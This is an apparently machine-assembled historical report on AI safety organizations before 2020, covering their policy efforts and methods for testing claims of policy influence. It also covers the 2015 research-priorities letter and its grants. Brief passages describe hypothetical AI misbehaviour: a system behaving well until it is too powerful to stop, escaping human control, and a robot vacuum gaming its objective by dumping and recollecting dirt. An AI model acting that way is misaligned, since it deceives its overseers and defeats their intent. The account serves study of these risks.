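# Policy-facing efforts by AI safety organizations before 2020, and what they changed

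## The organizations and their technical focus

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems doing what people want, including future systems that may be more capable than their builders. During the 2000s and 2010s, a few small organizations in Britain and the United States began working on it because they feared that advanced AI could escape human control. They mainly did research, much of it technical, but between 2014 and 2019 they also circulated open letters, drafted principles, gave evidence to parliaments and answered government consultations. Some of what they asked for happened, but it is unclear how much of it would have happened anyway.

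Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a capable enough AI could threaten people without any malice. A system pursuing almost any goal has a use for energy and raw materials, and it could deprive people of what they need to live by taking them. The paper also drew on the "intelligence explosion", an idea published by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, in which an AI that is good at AI research improves itself, the improved version does so again, and people quickly fall behind. It also warned that an unsafe system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, in which case early good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety.

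Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook, described the core problem more precisely. Suppose *n* variables describe the world and the designer's objective mentions only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Nothing in the objective keeps the other variables where people want them, and the system will often push them to extreme values if that improves the objective even slightly. If people care about one of those variables, the result meets the stated objective but isn't what they wanted.

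The worst case is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In a 2017 talk, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, explained why even a small chance of this mattered so much to people in the field. He estimated that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there would be 10,000 trillion future lives, so even slightly reducing the probability of extinction has a large expected value. He added that nobody should take the numbers too seriously.

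### Who they were

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of the organizations, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. They wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, by the institute's own account, Yudkowsky had realized that giving such a system human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned to that problem. For the next decade its staff mostly wrote and organized meetings. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) announced a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

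MIRI was never large. It spent $1.65 million in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 while expressing "strong reservations" about its research. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's total support at more than $14.7 million by July 2022.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives its fullest history, written by a long-serving member who warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. FHI's first funding was £1.3 million from James Martin, given through the Oxford Martin School for 2006 to 2012, which paid for three researchers besides the director. AI was not the main subject at first. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew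 into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Funding rose sharply afterwards, with Open Philanthropy giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. It closed in April 2024, after years of friction with the university's philosophy faculty.

Huw Price, a professor of philosophy, Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in November 2012. It grew slowly. University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* credits nine people with the centre's work, seven of whom took up their posts between April 2015 and October 2019. This source is an impact case study, in which a British university claims for public assessment that its research changed something outside academia. A second case study, University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence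 governance, ethics, and foresight*, covers the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). CFI opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, and had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Price was its academic director and Stephen Cave its executive director.

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates its founding to March 2014. According to FLI, volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran it at first; it now has more than 20 full-time staff. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* reports about 1,500 donations up to December 2022, and $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy. FLI also made grants, and FHI researchers received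 $1.8 million from the first round in 2015.

The last of the six, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), began at FHI. Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, which became GovAI in 2018. GovAI left Oxford and became independent in 2021.

The overlaps between these organizations affect how credit should be assigned. Price led or helped to found both Cambridge centres, Tallinn helped to found two of the six organizations, and FHI's former administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director. A letter or report with several of these names on it may be the work of one small group.

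### Why most of the effort was technical

MIRI was the most technical of these organizations. FHI was a philosophy institute that hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The Cambridge centres worked more on ethics, risk and governance than on algorithms. Still, the people who had thought longest about the dangers of AI had mostly concluded that the solution would come from computer science, and they published their reasons.

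Yudkowsky and his co-authors believed that the problem had a technical solution and would not go away without one. They illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Nobody could prove from its code that it would win, but a reader could establish that it searched for winning positions. Similarly, it might be possible to guarantee what a powerful AI would be trying to do after rewriting itself many times, even if nobody could predict the results. They called an AI with reliably benevolent aims "Friendly AI" and made it their primary approach.

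Six years later, the White House asked the public for advice on AI. MIRI replied with a list of research problems in three groups: writing objectives that capture what the operators intend, building systems that verifiably pursue those objectives, and making systems that tolerate their designers' mistakes. A mistake-tolerant system would, for example, let people shut it down and have no incentive to prevent or cause the shutdown. MIRI called this research "the best available tool" for the time being.

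Open Philanthropy asked its own advisers to review five of MIRI's recent results, and outside academics to review four of those five. The advisers broadly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that was already the leading approach to AI. Open Philanthropy, though a sympathetic funder, therefore doubted MIRI's approach. It did not doubt the case for technical research in general, which it considered badly neglected.

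The second line of argument concerned governments. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, suggested that the world regulate and restrict dangerous technologies, including AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues answered that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because AI promised such large benefits and such an advantage over competitors. They also thought an intelligence explosion might happen too fast for policy-makers to respond. MIRI went further in its 2016 submission and recommended against "broad regulatory interventions", arguing that experts disagreed widely about the future of AI and that the technology could save lives in the meantime. Dafoe wanted more policy work but was hardly more hopeful about officials. He said that stopping AI progress was politically infeasible and that many people in government were likely to dismiss the whole subject. He recalled that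 when an interviewer asked President Obama about superintelligence, Obama paused, then said his advisers did not see a pressing concern.

Another reason for the technical focus was a worry that public discussion could do harm. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay on a discussion forum, argued that governments might well be the first to build general AI and that hostility between them would make them reckless, so cooperation between states was worth working for. But its summary added that talking too openly about an arms race might speed one up. This reason is the least documented of all, possibly because anyone who believed it had cause to keep quiet. Dafoe said in 2017 that a lot of strategic thinking was not yet public, but he did not say why.

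The organizations also had very few people. The 2010 paper described the institute behind it as "too small" to do all the needed research, let alone anything else. FHI's researchers spent part of their early years on less relevant projects that brought in money. Credibility was also a problem. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and Sandberg writes that FHI members began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer practitioners who doubted that AI safety was a science at all. A group still trying to convince computer scientists presumably had little to show a government minister. Its natural audience was people working on AI, such as Demis Hassabis, who spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, when his company DeepMind was new.

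### The case for policy work as well

Nobody at these organizations thought policy was irrelevant. The 2010 paper already listed several research programmes worth starting, including better forecasting, ways for countries to cooperate on AI, and ways to avoid a race that might be won by whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed. But these were topics for study, and nobody was yet taking them to a parliament.

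Dafoe made the fuller argument in 2017, at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He conjectured that making an AI system safe may not be so hard if its developers have enough time to test it once it is built, much as drug companies run trials, but may be almost impossible without that time. If so, safety depends heavily on whether developers have the time and a reason to use it. A better algorithm cannot provide either, and companies and countries that are racing each other have neither. He therefore saw a need for people who understand races, military balances and institutions.

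Dafoe and MIRI agreed on this more than their conclusions suggest. MIRI's submission also held that scientists who fear losing a race will cut corners, and that any good policy should above all ensure that developers deploy powerful systems carefully, not hastily. It asked for incentives for companies and countries to cooperate. They disagreed about what to do now. MIRI wanted governments to fund research and otherwise mostly hold back, while Dafoe thought the study of governance was so far behind that it needed people immediately. He reported a remark from FLI's Asilomar conference that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years earlier, when only a handful of people in the world worked on safety full-time. He also thought that many long-term questions resembled present ones on a larger scale, so present policy was often the place to address them.

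Sandberg describes FHI's reasoning in much the same way, though with hindsight. He says a technical solution might not be enough, because somebody would still have to get developers to adopt it.

MIRI later changed its mind about governments. Its leaders grew pessimistic about technical progress around 2020 and shifted much of their effort to public communication in 2023. In 2025 they published a draft international agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence, roughly the kind of treaty their predecessors had thought hard to enforce. This is some evidence about how MIRI's focus on technical research turned out, but little evidence that lobbying in 2010 would have gone better, since MIRI itself dates the wider public discussion to the success of ChatGPT.

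### What they tried between 2014 and 2019

Most policy work in these years aimed at soft law, meaning principles, pledges and guidelines that set expectations without legal force. In Britain, much of this work went to select committees, which are groups of members from one parliamentary chamber. These committees take evidence and make recommendations that the government must answer but need not follow.

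*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) has a first version dating from 2016, so any account of its influence has to start from that year. The White House (2016) received 161 responses to its request for information, including one from MIRI. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI welcomed the government report that came out in October. Several of the Cambridge entries are based on the university's own case studies.

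| Date | Effort | Who | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Founding of FLI | Tegmark, Tallinn and three others | – |
| 2015 | Open letter on research priorities, linked to a conference in Puerto Rico | FLI | AI researchers |
| 2015 to 2018 | Open letters and a pledge on autonomous weapons | FLI, with AI researchers | Governments, the UN, companies |
| October 2015 | Talk on AI and international security | Bostrom (FHI) | United Nations |
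| 2016 | First version of the paper on policy for superintelligent AI | FHI | Scholars and policy-makers |
| 2016 | Response to the request for information on AI | MIRI | White House |
| 2016 | Proposal for a standing body on AI | Price (CFI) | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee |
| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | FLI | AI researchers and companies |
| 2017 | Paper on openness in AI development | Bostrom (FHI) | Scholars and policy-makers |
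| 2017 | Report *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* | Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism | Finnish foreign ministry and other governments |
| 2017 | Start of the programme that became GovAI | FHI | – |
| 2017 to 2018 | Written evidence on AI | CFI, among others | House of Lords AI committee |
| February 2018 | Workshop on AI and security | CFI | AI companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind |
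| 2018 | Report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | FHI and CSER | Governments and AI laboratories |
| 2018 | Contributions to talks on lethal autonomous weapons | CSER | United Nations |
| By February 2019 | All-party parliamentary group for future generations | CSER, with MPs and peers | UK parliament |
| By early 2020 | Two written submissions on AI policy | CSER | European Commission |

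From 2021 to 2024, FLI campaigned to write a particular clause into a binding law, the European Union's AI Act, which had not been the aim of any of these earlier efforts. The campaign falls outside the period but belongs to the same history, because FLI was also behind the early letters and the Asilomar principles. It was now trying to put duties on the makers of general-purpose AI, meaning models or systems that can serve many different tasks, including ones their developers did not plan for. The campaign is also easier to check than most of the entries above, because a bill's drafts and amendments are published, so one can see when a clause appeared and who had been asking for it.

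## How to test a claim of policy influence

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the effort. Suppose a research centre asks a government to fund work on AI safety, and the government does so a year later. If ministers had already decided to spend the money, the centre had no counterfactual influence, however good its arguments were. If they would otherwise have funded the work two years later than they did, the centre's influence was to bring the funding forward by two years. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the effort, so a claim of influence is always an inference.

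A campaigner who claims to have influenced a policy may mean any of four things. Access means people in authority listened, for example by inviting someone to give evidence. Attention means they cited or discussed the work. Text means they adopted the work's wording or a recognizable version of its proposal. Effect means somebody then behaved differently, for example when a ministry spent money or a company held back a product.

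These steps tend to come in that order, but none guarantees the next. A committee can hear a witness and ignore him, or quote him in support of a conclusion it had already reached. It can copy his proposal into a recommendation that the government then rejects. Even a binding clause may have no effect if companies were already doing what it requires. The steps can also be missing altogether, since a phone call from a trusted adviser may change a decision without leaving a citation or a borrowed phrase.

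Access and attention are the easiest to count. Overton, a company that tracks citations of research in policy documents, supplied data for an official study of British universities' impact, and such data are a fair measure of attention. But an official may cite a paper to reject it, or to justify a decision that somebody else made, and a citation count includes these cases along with those of real influence.

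### Process tracing

Nobody can compare a committee's report with the one the committee would have written without a particular submission. Process tracing, a method political scientists use to study single cases, instead examines each link between the supposed cause and the outcome. For a submission to a select committee to have influenced its report, somebody had to read the submission, that reader had to be in a position to change the draft, and the draft had to move toward the submission's recommendations.

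*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence by how it affects a claim. A hoop test is one that a true claim must pass. For example, a submission can have influenced a report only if it arrived before the members settled the text, so a later arrival rules the claim out. Passing proves little, because every other submission that arrived in time also passes. A smoking-gun test is one that only a true claim is likely to pass. An email in which the drafter proposes using the submission's wording would pass this test, as would a misprint that appears in the submission and again in the report. Failing it weakens the claim only somewhat, since most drafters leave no such email and most submissions contain no such misprint.

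Much evidence is weaker than either, and Collier calls it a straw in the wind. The strongest kind, a "doubly decisive" finding, would both confirm the claim and eliminate its rivals, but evaluators rarely have any, according to BetterEvaluation, a website for people who evaluate programmes and policies.

Collier warns against taking these categories rigidly, because the strength of a piece of evidence depends on what else one knows. For example, if a submission and a report both call for "human oversight" of AI, the match is only a straw in the wind, because many people writing about AI use the phrase. If both contain the same odd definition with the same list of exceptions, the match is close to a smoking gun. Some evaluators therefore ask about the "uniqueness" of evidence instead of its sufficiency. The reviewer in MandE NEWS's *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* doubted that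 the new vocabulary helps much, though uniqueness does seem to be the right test for matching wording.

Before explaining a change, one has to establish that it happened. Collier illustrates this with a 1999 study by Nina Tannenwald, who argued that horror at the use of atomic bombs in 1945 grew into a taboo, and that this taboo helped to keep the United States from using nuclear weapons in later crises. She had to show that people were horrified, that the reaction was widespread and that it amounted to a taboo before she could weigh the taboo against other explanations for American restraint. Similarly, someone who credits a set of AI principles with changing what companies do needs to show that people in those companies took the principles seriously, and what the companies were doing before.

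The remaining step is to check rival causes. A government might act on AI because of a news story, lobbying by companies, a rival country's strategy, or its own officials' reading. An investigator should ask what traces each of these would have left, and search for those traces as hard as for traces of the favoured cause. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with showing that competing explanations need not exclude one another. Proof that a company lobbied for a clause is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the influence of a think tank that also asked for it.

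### Putting numbers on it

The four tests treat evidence as passing or failing, while in practice it comes in degrees. Collier's addendum recommends Bayesian methods for this reason. Bayes' rule tells one how far to revise a belief in the light of new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Write *H* for the claim that the submission mattered and *E* for the evidence:

odds of *H* after seeing *E* = odds of *H* before × [probability of *E* if *H* is true ÷ probability of *E* if *H* is false]

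The expression in square brackets is the likelihood ratio. To use invented numbers, suppose that before looking at the report, an investigator gives the submission a 10% chance of having mattered, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks she would find matching wording 60% of the time if the submission mattered and 15% of the time if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. If she finds a match, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

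In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such submissions, 100 influenced policy, and 60 of those show matching wording. Of the 900 that had no influence, 135 also show it. Only 60 of the 195 matches therefore reflect real influence. Matching wording roughly triples the probability of influence, from 10% to about 31%, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

Other kinds of evidence move the same 10% by different amounts, again with invented figures:

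| Evidence | Probability if the submission mattered | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it mattered, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching wording | 60% | 15% | 4 | 31% |
| No matching wording | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 5% |
| Matching wording, when many others asked for the same thing | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% |
| A friendly testimonial that the claimant requested | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 11% |
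| No public trace of confidential advice | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 10% |

If the investigator also found a drafter's email that was ten times more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds would rise from 4:9 to 40:9, or a probability of about 82%. This multiplication is valid only if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first. A letter from an official who has just read the claimant's account of events, for example, would not be independent of that account, because it would mostly repeat it.

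It is easy to overstate influence without noticing, either by starting with too high a probability or by searching too widely for a match. The White House's request for information drew 161 responses. If exactly one of them had decided the content of some paragraph in the resulting report, and nothing else distinguished them, each would start at odds of 1 to 160, and the same fourfold match would raise its probability only to about 2.4%. And someone who compares every sentence of a long submission with every recommendation of a long report will almost certainly find a match somewhere, even if the submission had no influence.

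### Why the credit is hard to divide

Suppose two organizations ask a committee for the same thing, and either request would have been enough. If only one had asked, the outcome would have been the same, so neither had any counterfactual influence, although together they brought it about. If the committee would have acted only because both asked, each can truthfully claim full credit, and the claims add up to 200%. With hundreds of submissions, several of which make the same request, some mixture of the two cases is likely, and there is usually no way to know which mixture.

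Testing a claim of influence also requires considering who else would have stepped in. A committee that wants to hear from a philosopher about long-term risk will find one. If the first choice had declined, the second might have given nearly the same evidence, in which case the first had considerable access but little counterfactual influence. Because the organizations in this field overlapped so much, three submissions with the same request may come from one circle of people. They may also come from people whom that circle persuaded, a form of influence that would not be visible in a list of submissions.

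Better evidence is sometimes available. If a proposal first appears in a single submission and others adopt it with acknowledgement, the dates can show who had the idea first, but not that the idea would have been missing without that submission.

### The Research Excellence Framework

For the British university centres, much of the evidence of influence comes from impact case studies they wrote for the Research Excellence Framework 2021 (REF). The REF is a periodic assessment by the UK's four higher education funding bodies, in which expert panels grade each university's research, the impact of that research outside academia, and its research environment. The University of Salford's *Impact Case Study Resource Fund 2019/20* (2019) states that impact made up 25% of the 2021 assessment, up from 20% in the previous round.

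The formal standard is counterfactual. The REF 2021 guidance required research to have made a "distinct and material contribution" to the impact, such that the impact "would not have occurred or would have been significantly reduced" without it. Panels were to grade a case study as unclassified if they found no such contribution. Universities also had to acknowledge other important research behind the same change.

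The definition of impact was much looser. It covered any effect on policy, behaviour, or an audience's awareness, attitudes or understanding, among other things. So a university could meet it with what this report calls attention or text, without showing that a government had done anything differently.

The panels also had little to check the claims with. A case study could be at most five pages long, with a suggested 750 words for the impact itself and about ten corroborating sources. Panels were supposed to judge each case from its text, without following up references or gathering more material, and the sources were for audit only. Fast Track Impact's *Latest REF2021 intelligence* (2019) reported that a university could name up to five people for the REF team to contact, and that the team did not expect to contact more than five about any one case. Under later REF 2021 rules, universities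 could keep the corroborating evidence themselves in case of an audit, and this would not affect the assessment.

The volume and quality of research, as measured by the REF, determine about £1.3 billion a year in block grants to English universities, according to *QR funding and the REF*, an explainer from the national research funder, UKRI. Collett (2024), in *What is the value of four star REF outputs*, calculated that a top-graded case study typically earned about £110,000 in 2023–24 in medicine, science and engineering, and about £60,000 in the social sciences and humanities. If funding stayed level over the eight years for which the results are likely to count, the totals would be £880,000 and £480,000 respectively. The amounts vary widely because big departments need fewer case studies per researcher, so each one brings in more money. The consultancy Technopolis estimated that preparing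 the impact material cost universities £141 million, or somewhat over £20,000 per case study, as reported in EdCentral's *Universities spent average of £3 million each on 2021 REF*.

The universities had good reason to give the most favourable true description of events, though none of this means that they made things up. They also chose the witnesses. REF 2021 advised people writing testimonials to discuss the contribution and its impact with the researchers first, and then to send the letter directly to them. That is a sensible way to get the facts right, but it is unlikely to produce an independent opinion. The same advice suggested saying whether the research was the main piece of evidence or one of many, and a frank answer would be more useful than the rest of the letter. But an official who thought the research had made no difference was unlikely to be asked for a letter, and if he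 did write one, the university could leave it out.

University of Oxford's *AI*, the case study on FHI's work, shows how mixed such evidence can be. To support a claim about philanthropic funding, Oxford listed an email from a programme officer at Open Philanthropy. The officer was very well placed to know why Open Philanthropy funds AI safety, but Open Philanthropy was also a large donor to FHI, and donors generally like to think that they chose well. Oxford also wrote that a parliamentary committee made a recommendation "following testimony" from Bostrom. This establishes the order of events, so the claim passes a hoop test.

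### What the case studies leave out

Case studies can show that a researcher gave evidence on a certain day, that a report cites him in a certain paragraph, or that an official was willing to sign a statement about his work. This is often enough to establish that he had access to policymakers and got their attention, and sometimes that he influenced the wording of a document. Readers can check the public documents. Case studies are weaker evidence of effect, and their evidence about what would have happened without the work is usually only the word of the claimant and of people the claimant selected.

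The case studies also omit failures. The guidance told universities to submit their strongest examples and did not require a representative selection. A department with fewer than 20 researchers needed two case studies, however many attempts at influence it had made. So one can't use the case studies to work out how often such attempts succeed, which is the number one would want as a starting probability.

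Two universities could claim the same impact without splitting the credit if each had made a distinct contribution. Fast Track Impact's *Everything you need to know about the final REF2021 guidance on impact* noted that they could even describe it in identical words. Oxford, for instance, claimed to have informed a call for a standing commission on AI, and Price at Cambridge had proposed the same kind of body to the same committee. Adding up the case studies would therefore count some changes more than once.

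Stevenson, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies*, analysed more than 6,000 of these documents for the funding bodies and concluded that British research had affected society significantly and in many ways. That conclusion is somewhat circular as a test of influence, since universities wrote every document to demonstrate impact. The study's descriptive findings are more useful here. The researchers found no single route from research to impact and thought a balanced set of metrics would be hard to devise. The average time from the start of the research to the end of the impact was about ten years. The assessment only counted impact up to the end of 2020, so work on AI governance that began in 2016 or 2017 had three or four years to show results. Some of its results may have come too late to count, and the universities had an incentive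 to emphasise early signs such as citations.

The American organizations had no equivalent exercise. MIRI and FLI had to satisfy donors, but no public assessor asked them for dated sources and signed letters. British academic centres may look more influential than the American organizations partly because they kept better records.

None of these methods works for confidential advice. If a researcher briefs a minister privately, there may be no citation, no published draft and no witness who is free to talk. Finding no trace then means almost nothing, because one would expect to find none whether the advice worked or not, as in the last row of the table. Real influence goes unrecorded, and anyone can hint at private influence without much risk of contradiction. The REF let universities ask for a case study to stay unpublished and, for national security matters, restrict it to assessors with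 clearance. That may have helped the panels but not anyone else, and the REF team was to destroy the unpublished case studies once it no longer needed them. Tannenwald could use official documents and memoirs to find out what American leaders had thought about nuclear weapons, but she was writing half a century after Hiroshima.

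## The 2015 open letter on research priorities

FLI was less than a year old when it brought leading AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference from 2 to 5 January 2015. The meeting produced an open letter calling for research on keeping AI safe and useful. Within days of the letter's publication, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, promised $10 million for such research.

### The conference and the letter

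The guests included people who had worried about advanced AI for years and people who were building it. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names an organizing committee of eleven, including all three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell. Tallinn paid for the event. Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants. Sessions covered the economy, how and when someone might build human-level AI, whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", and law and ethics. Bostrom and Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky sat on its panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. The organizers admitted no journalists and barred anyone from repeating a speaker's remarks without permission. The published programme lists professors, company founders and Google's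 general counsel as speakers and panellists, but nobody from a government.

The letter circulated at the conference, according to a participant's note on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015). It was public by 11 January, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should study how to get them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more research to make AI robust and beneficial, explaining only that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and they asked nothing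 of governments.

Many leading figures in AI signed the letter, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, as well as Norvig, DeepMind's founders, Ilya Sutskever (then at Google) and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker NVIDIA. The presidents of two of the main international AI bodies also signed, Tom Dietterich of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and Francesca Rossi of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The letter had about 8,600 signatures by the end of 2015 and has 11,251 now.

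### What the attached document covered

The letter referred readers to a longer document for examples of the research it recommended. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI drafted it, and many of the conference's participants commented on it. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), the version dated 23 January, gives policy a real but minor place. Its short-term part opens with economics, including which jobs AI would automate first and whether a basic income would help. The next section, on law and ethics, covers who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone, how AI surveillance affects privacy, and whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them.

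"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" raised only two questions about public policy in general: which policies are worth studying, and by what criteria should people judge them? It suggested sensible criteria, such as whether a policy can be enforced, whether others can verify compliance, and whether the policy can adapt as circumstances change. But it recommended no policy. In a revised version with the same title, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) extended the first question to include how such policies might be enacted.

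The computer science was much more developed. The authors divided it into four problems:

- Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified.
- Validity means making sure that those were the right properties to specify.
- Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means letting people correct the system once it is running.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" explains the gap between verification and validity with a theorem of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A designer can prove such a theorem and still get a bad result, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container will repeatedly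 dump and collect the same dirt, which satisfies ψ but leaves the floor dirty. No proof can rule this out, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

The long-term section of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" covered systems that could outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Without claiming that such systems were likely, it argued that a non-negligible probability was enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes against fires they don't expect. One of its research problems was how to verify a system that rewrites itself many times, which MIRI had been working on for years.

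### The grants

Musk announced his donation on 15 January and gave this reason for it: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). FLI then invited applications for about $6 million of the money. The call for applications, printed in Communications of the ACM, favoured work that would still hold if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", which gave the grant programme a longer-term focus than the letter.

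About 300 teams applied, asking for roughly $100 million in total. Reviewers invited about a quarter of them to submit full proposals, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 winners. Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. FLI has given the total awarded as $7.1 million and, more recently, $6.5 million. The individual grants in its annual report add up to $6,704,830.

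Sorting those grants by their titles and summaries gives the following split:

| Type of work | Grants | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 25 | $4.03 million | 60% |
| Policy, ethics, forecasting and strategy | 10 | $2.47 million | 37% |
| Training courses | 2 | $0.20 million | 3% |

A few cases are hard to classify. Michael Wellman's $200,000 study of trading algorithms was mostly simulation, but he also planned to design market rules and regulation. Counting it as policy would raise the policy share to 40%.

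The policy share is large for a letter with so little policy in it, mainly because of one award. Bostrom received $1.5 million, more than a fifth of all the money, for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Without that award, policy and related work would have had 19% of the remainder. FLI had planned for something like this, since its call for proposals had a separate category for new centres on policy and forecasting. The other policy grants were small, including $136,918 for Heather Roff to study human control of autonomous weapons, $125,000 for Michael Wooldridge to work on a code of ethics for AI research, and $69,000 for Moshe Vardi to hold a meeting in Washington on AI and jobs, where he hoped to reach policy-makers.

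In its account of its own grant, Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that FLI's programme would have funded the extra projects without its money. It also thought some of the winners would probably have found money elsewhere, though it doubted that most would. It considered the benefit to the field more important, because this was the first call for proposals explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. It complained that FLI had described the first-round applications too favourably, and that some strong applicants had dropped out, possibly because the grants were small relative to the effort of applying. It suspected that these withdrawals partly explained why the winners included rather little work on deep learning.

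The grants produced research. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists 43 papers. One is on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method by which a machine learns what a person wants by working with them. Another, by researchers at FHI and DeepMind, is on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. But the list is a poor measure of what the money added. It includes a technical report from 2013, two years before anyone received a grant. In 2018, FLI spent another $2 million of Musk's donation on ten grants (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*).

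### Did the letter make AI safety respectable?

Tegmark wrote in the annual report that FLI was delighted to have helped the "beneficial AI movement go mainstream" in 2015. There is some evidence for this. AAAI's magazine reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed the open letter, many of them AAAI Fellows, a rank the society gives to distinguished researchers. Three hundred teams submitted proposals on the subject. Five years later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda explicitly concerned with human extinction, still presented many of its proposals as ways to pursue the 2015 priorities.

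The signatures are weak evidence that the signers were worried about superintelligence. Almost any engineer would agree that AI systems should do what people want, so someone who considered superintelligence a fantasy could have signed as readily as Bostrom did. In the terms of the previous section, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The signatures do show that prominent researchers didn't mind appearing on the same list as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which may have mattered more to a young researcher choosing a subject than anything in the letter's text.

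Later statements by signatories are warmer, but some of the warmest came from grant recipients. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Rossi as saying that the programme "fills a gap" in international funding, and Dietterich welcomed the grants on AAAI's behalf in an interview with Etopia News (2015). Rossi had just won $275,000 and Dietterich $200,000. But neither had signed the letter for the money, because both signed before Musk announced his donation.

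It is also unclear how disreputable the subject had been. AAAI had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09, and its two chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman, helped organize the Puerto Rico conference. Stanford had announced a hundred-year study of AI, and AAAI had a committee on AI's impact and ethics. Russell and his co-authors cited all of these and called their own document a "natural continuation" of this work. The letter therefore brought together senior people who were already interested, and probably spread that interest to others.

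Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, is the most obvious rival cause. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* links recent growth in the area to the book, which Musk and Bill Gates had both endorsed. Stephen Hawking had also spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong post, predicted that 2015 would be "another extraordinary year" for AI risk going mainstream, which implies that 2014 had been one too. AI was also improving, which gave researchers a reason to think about its effects regardless of what anyone wrote.

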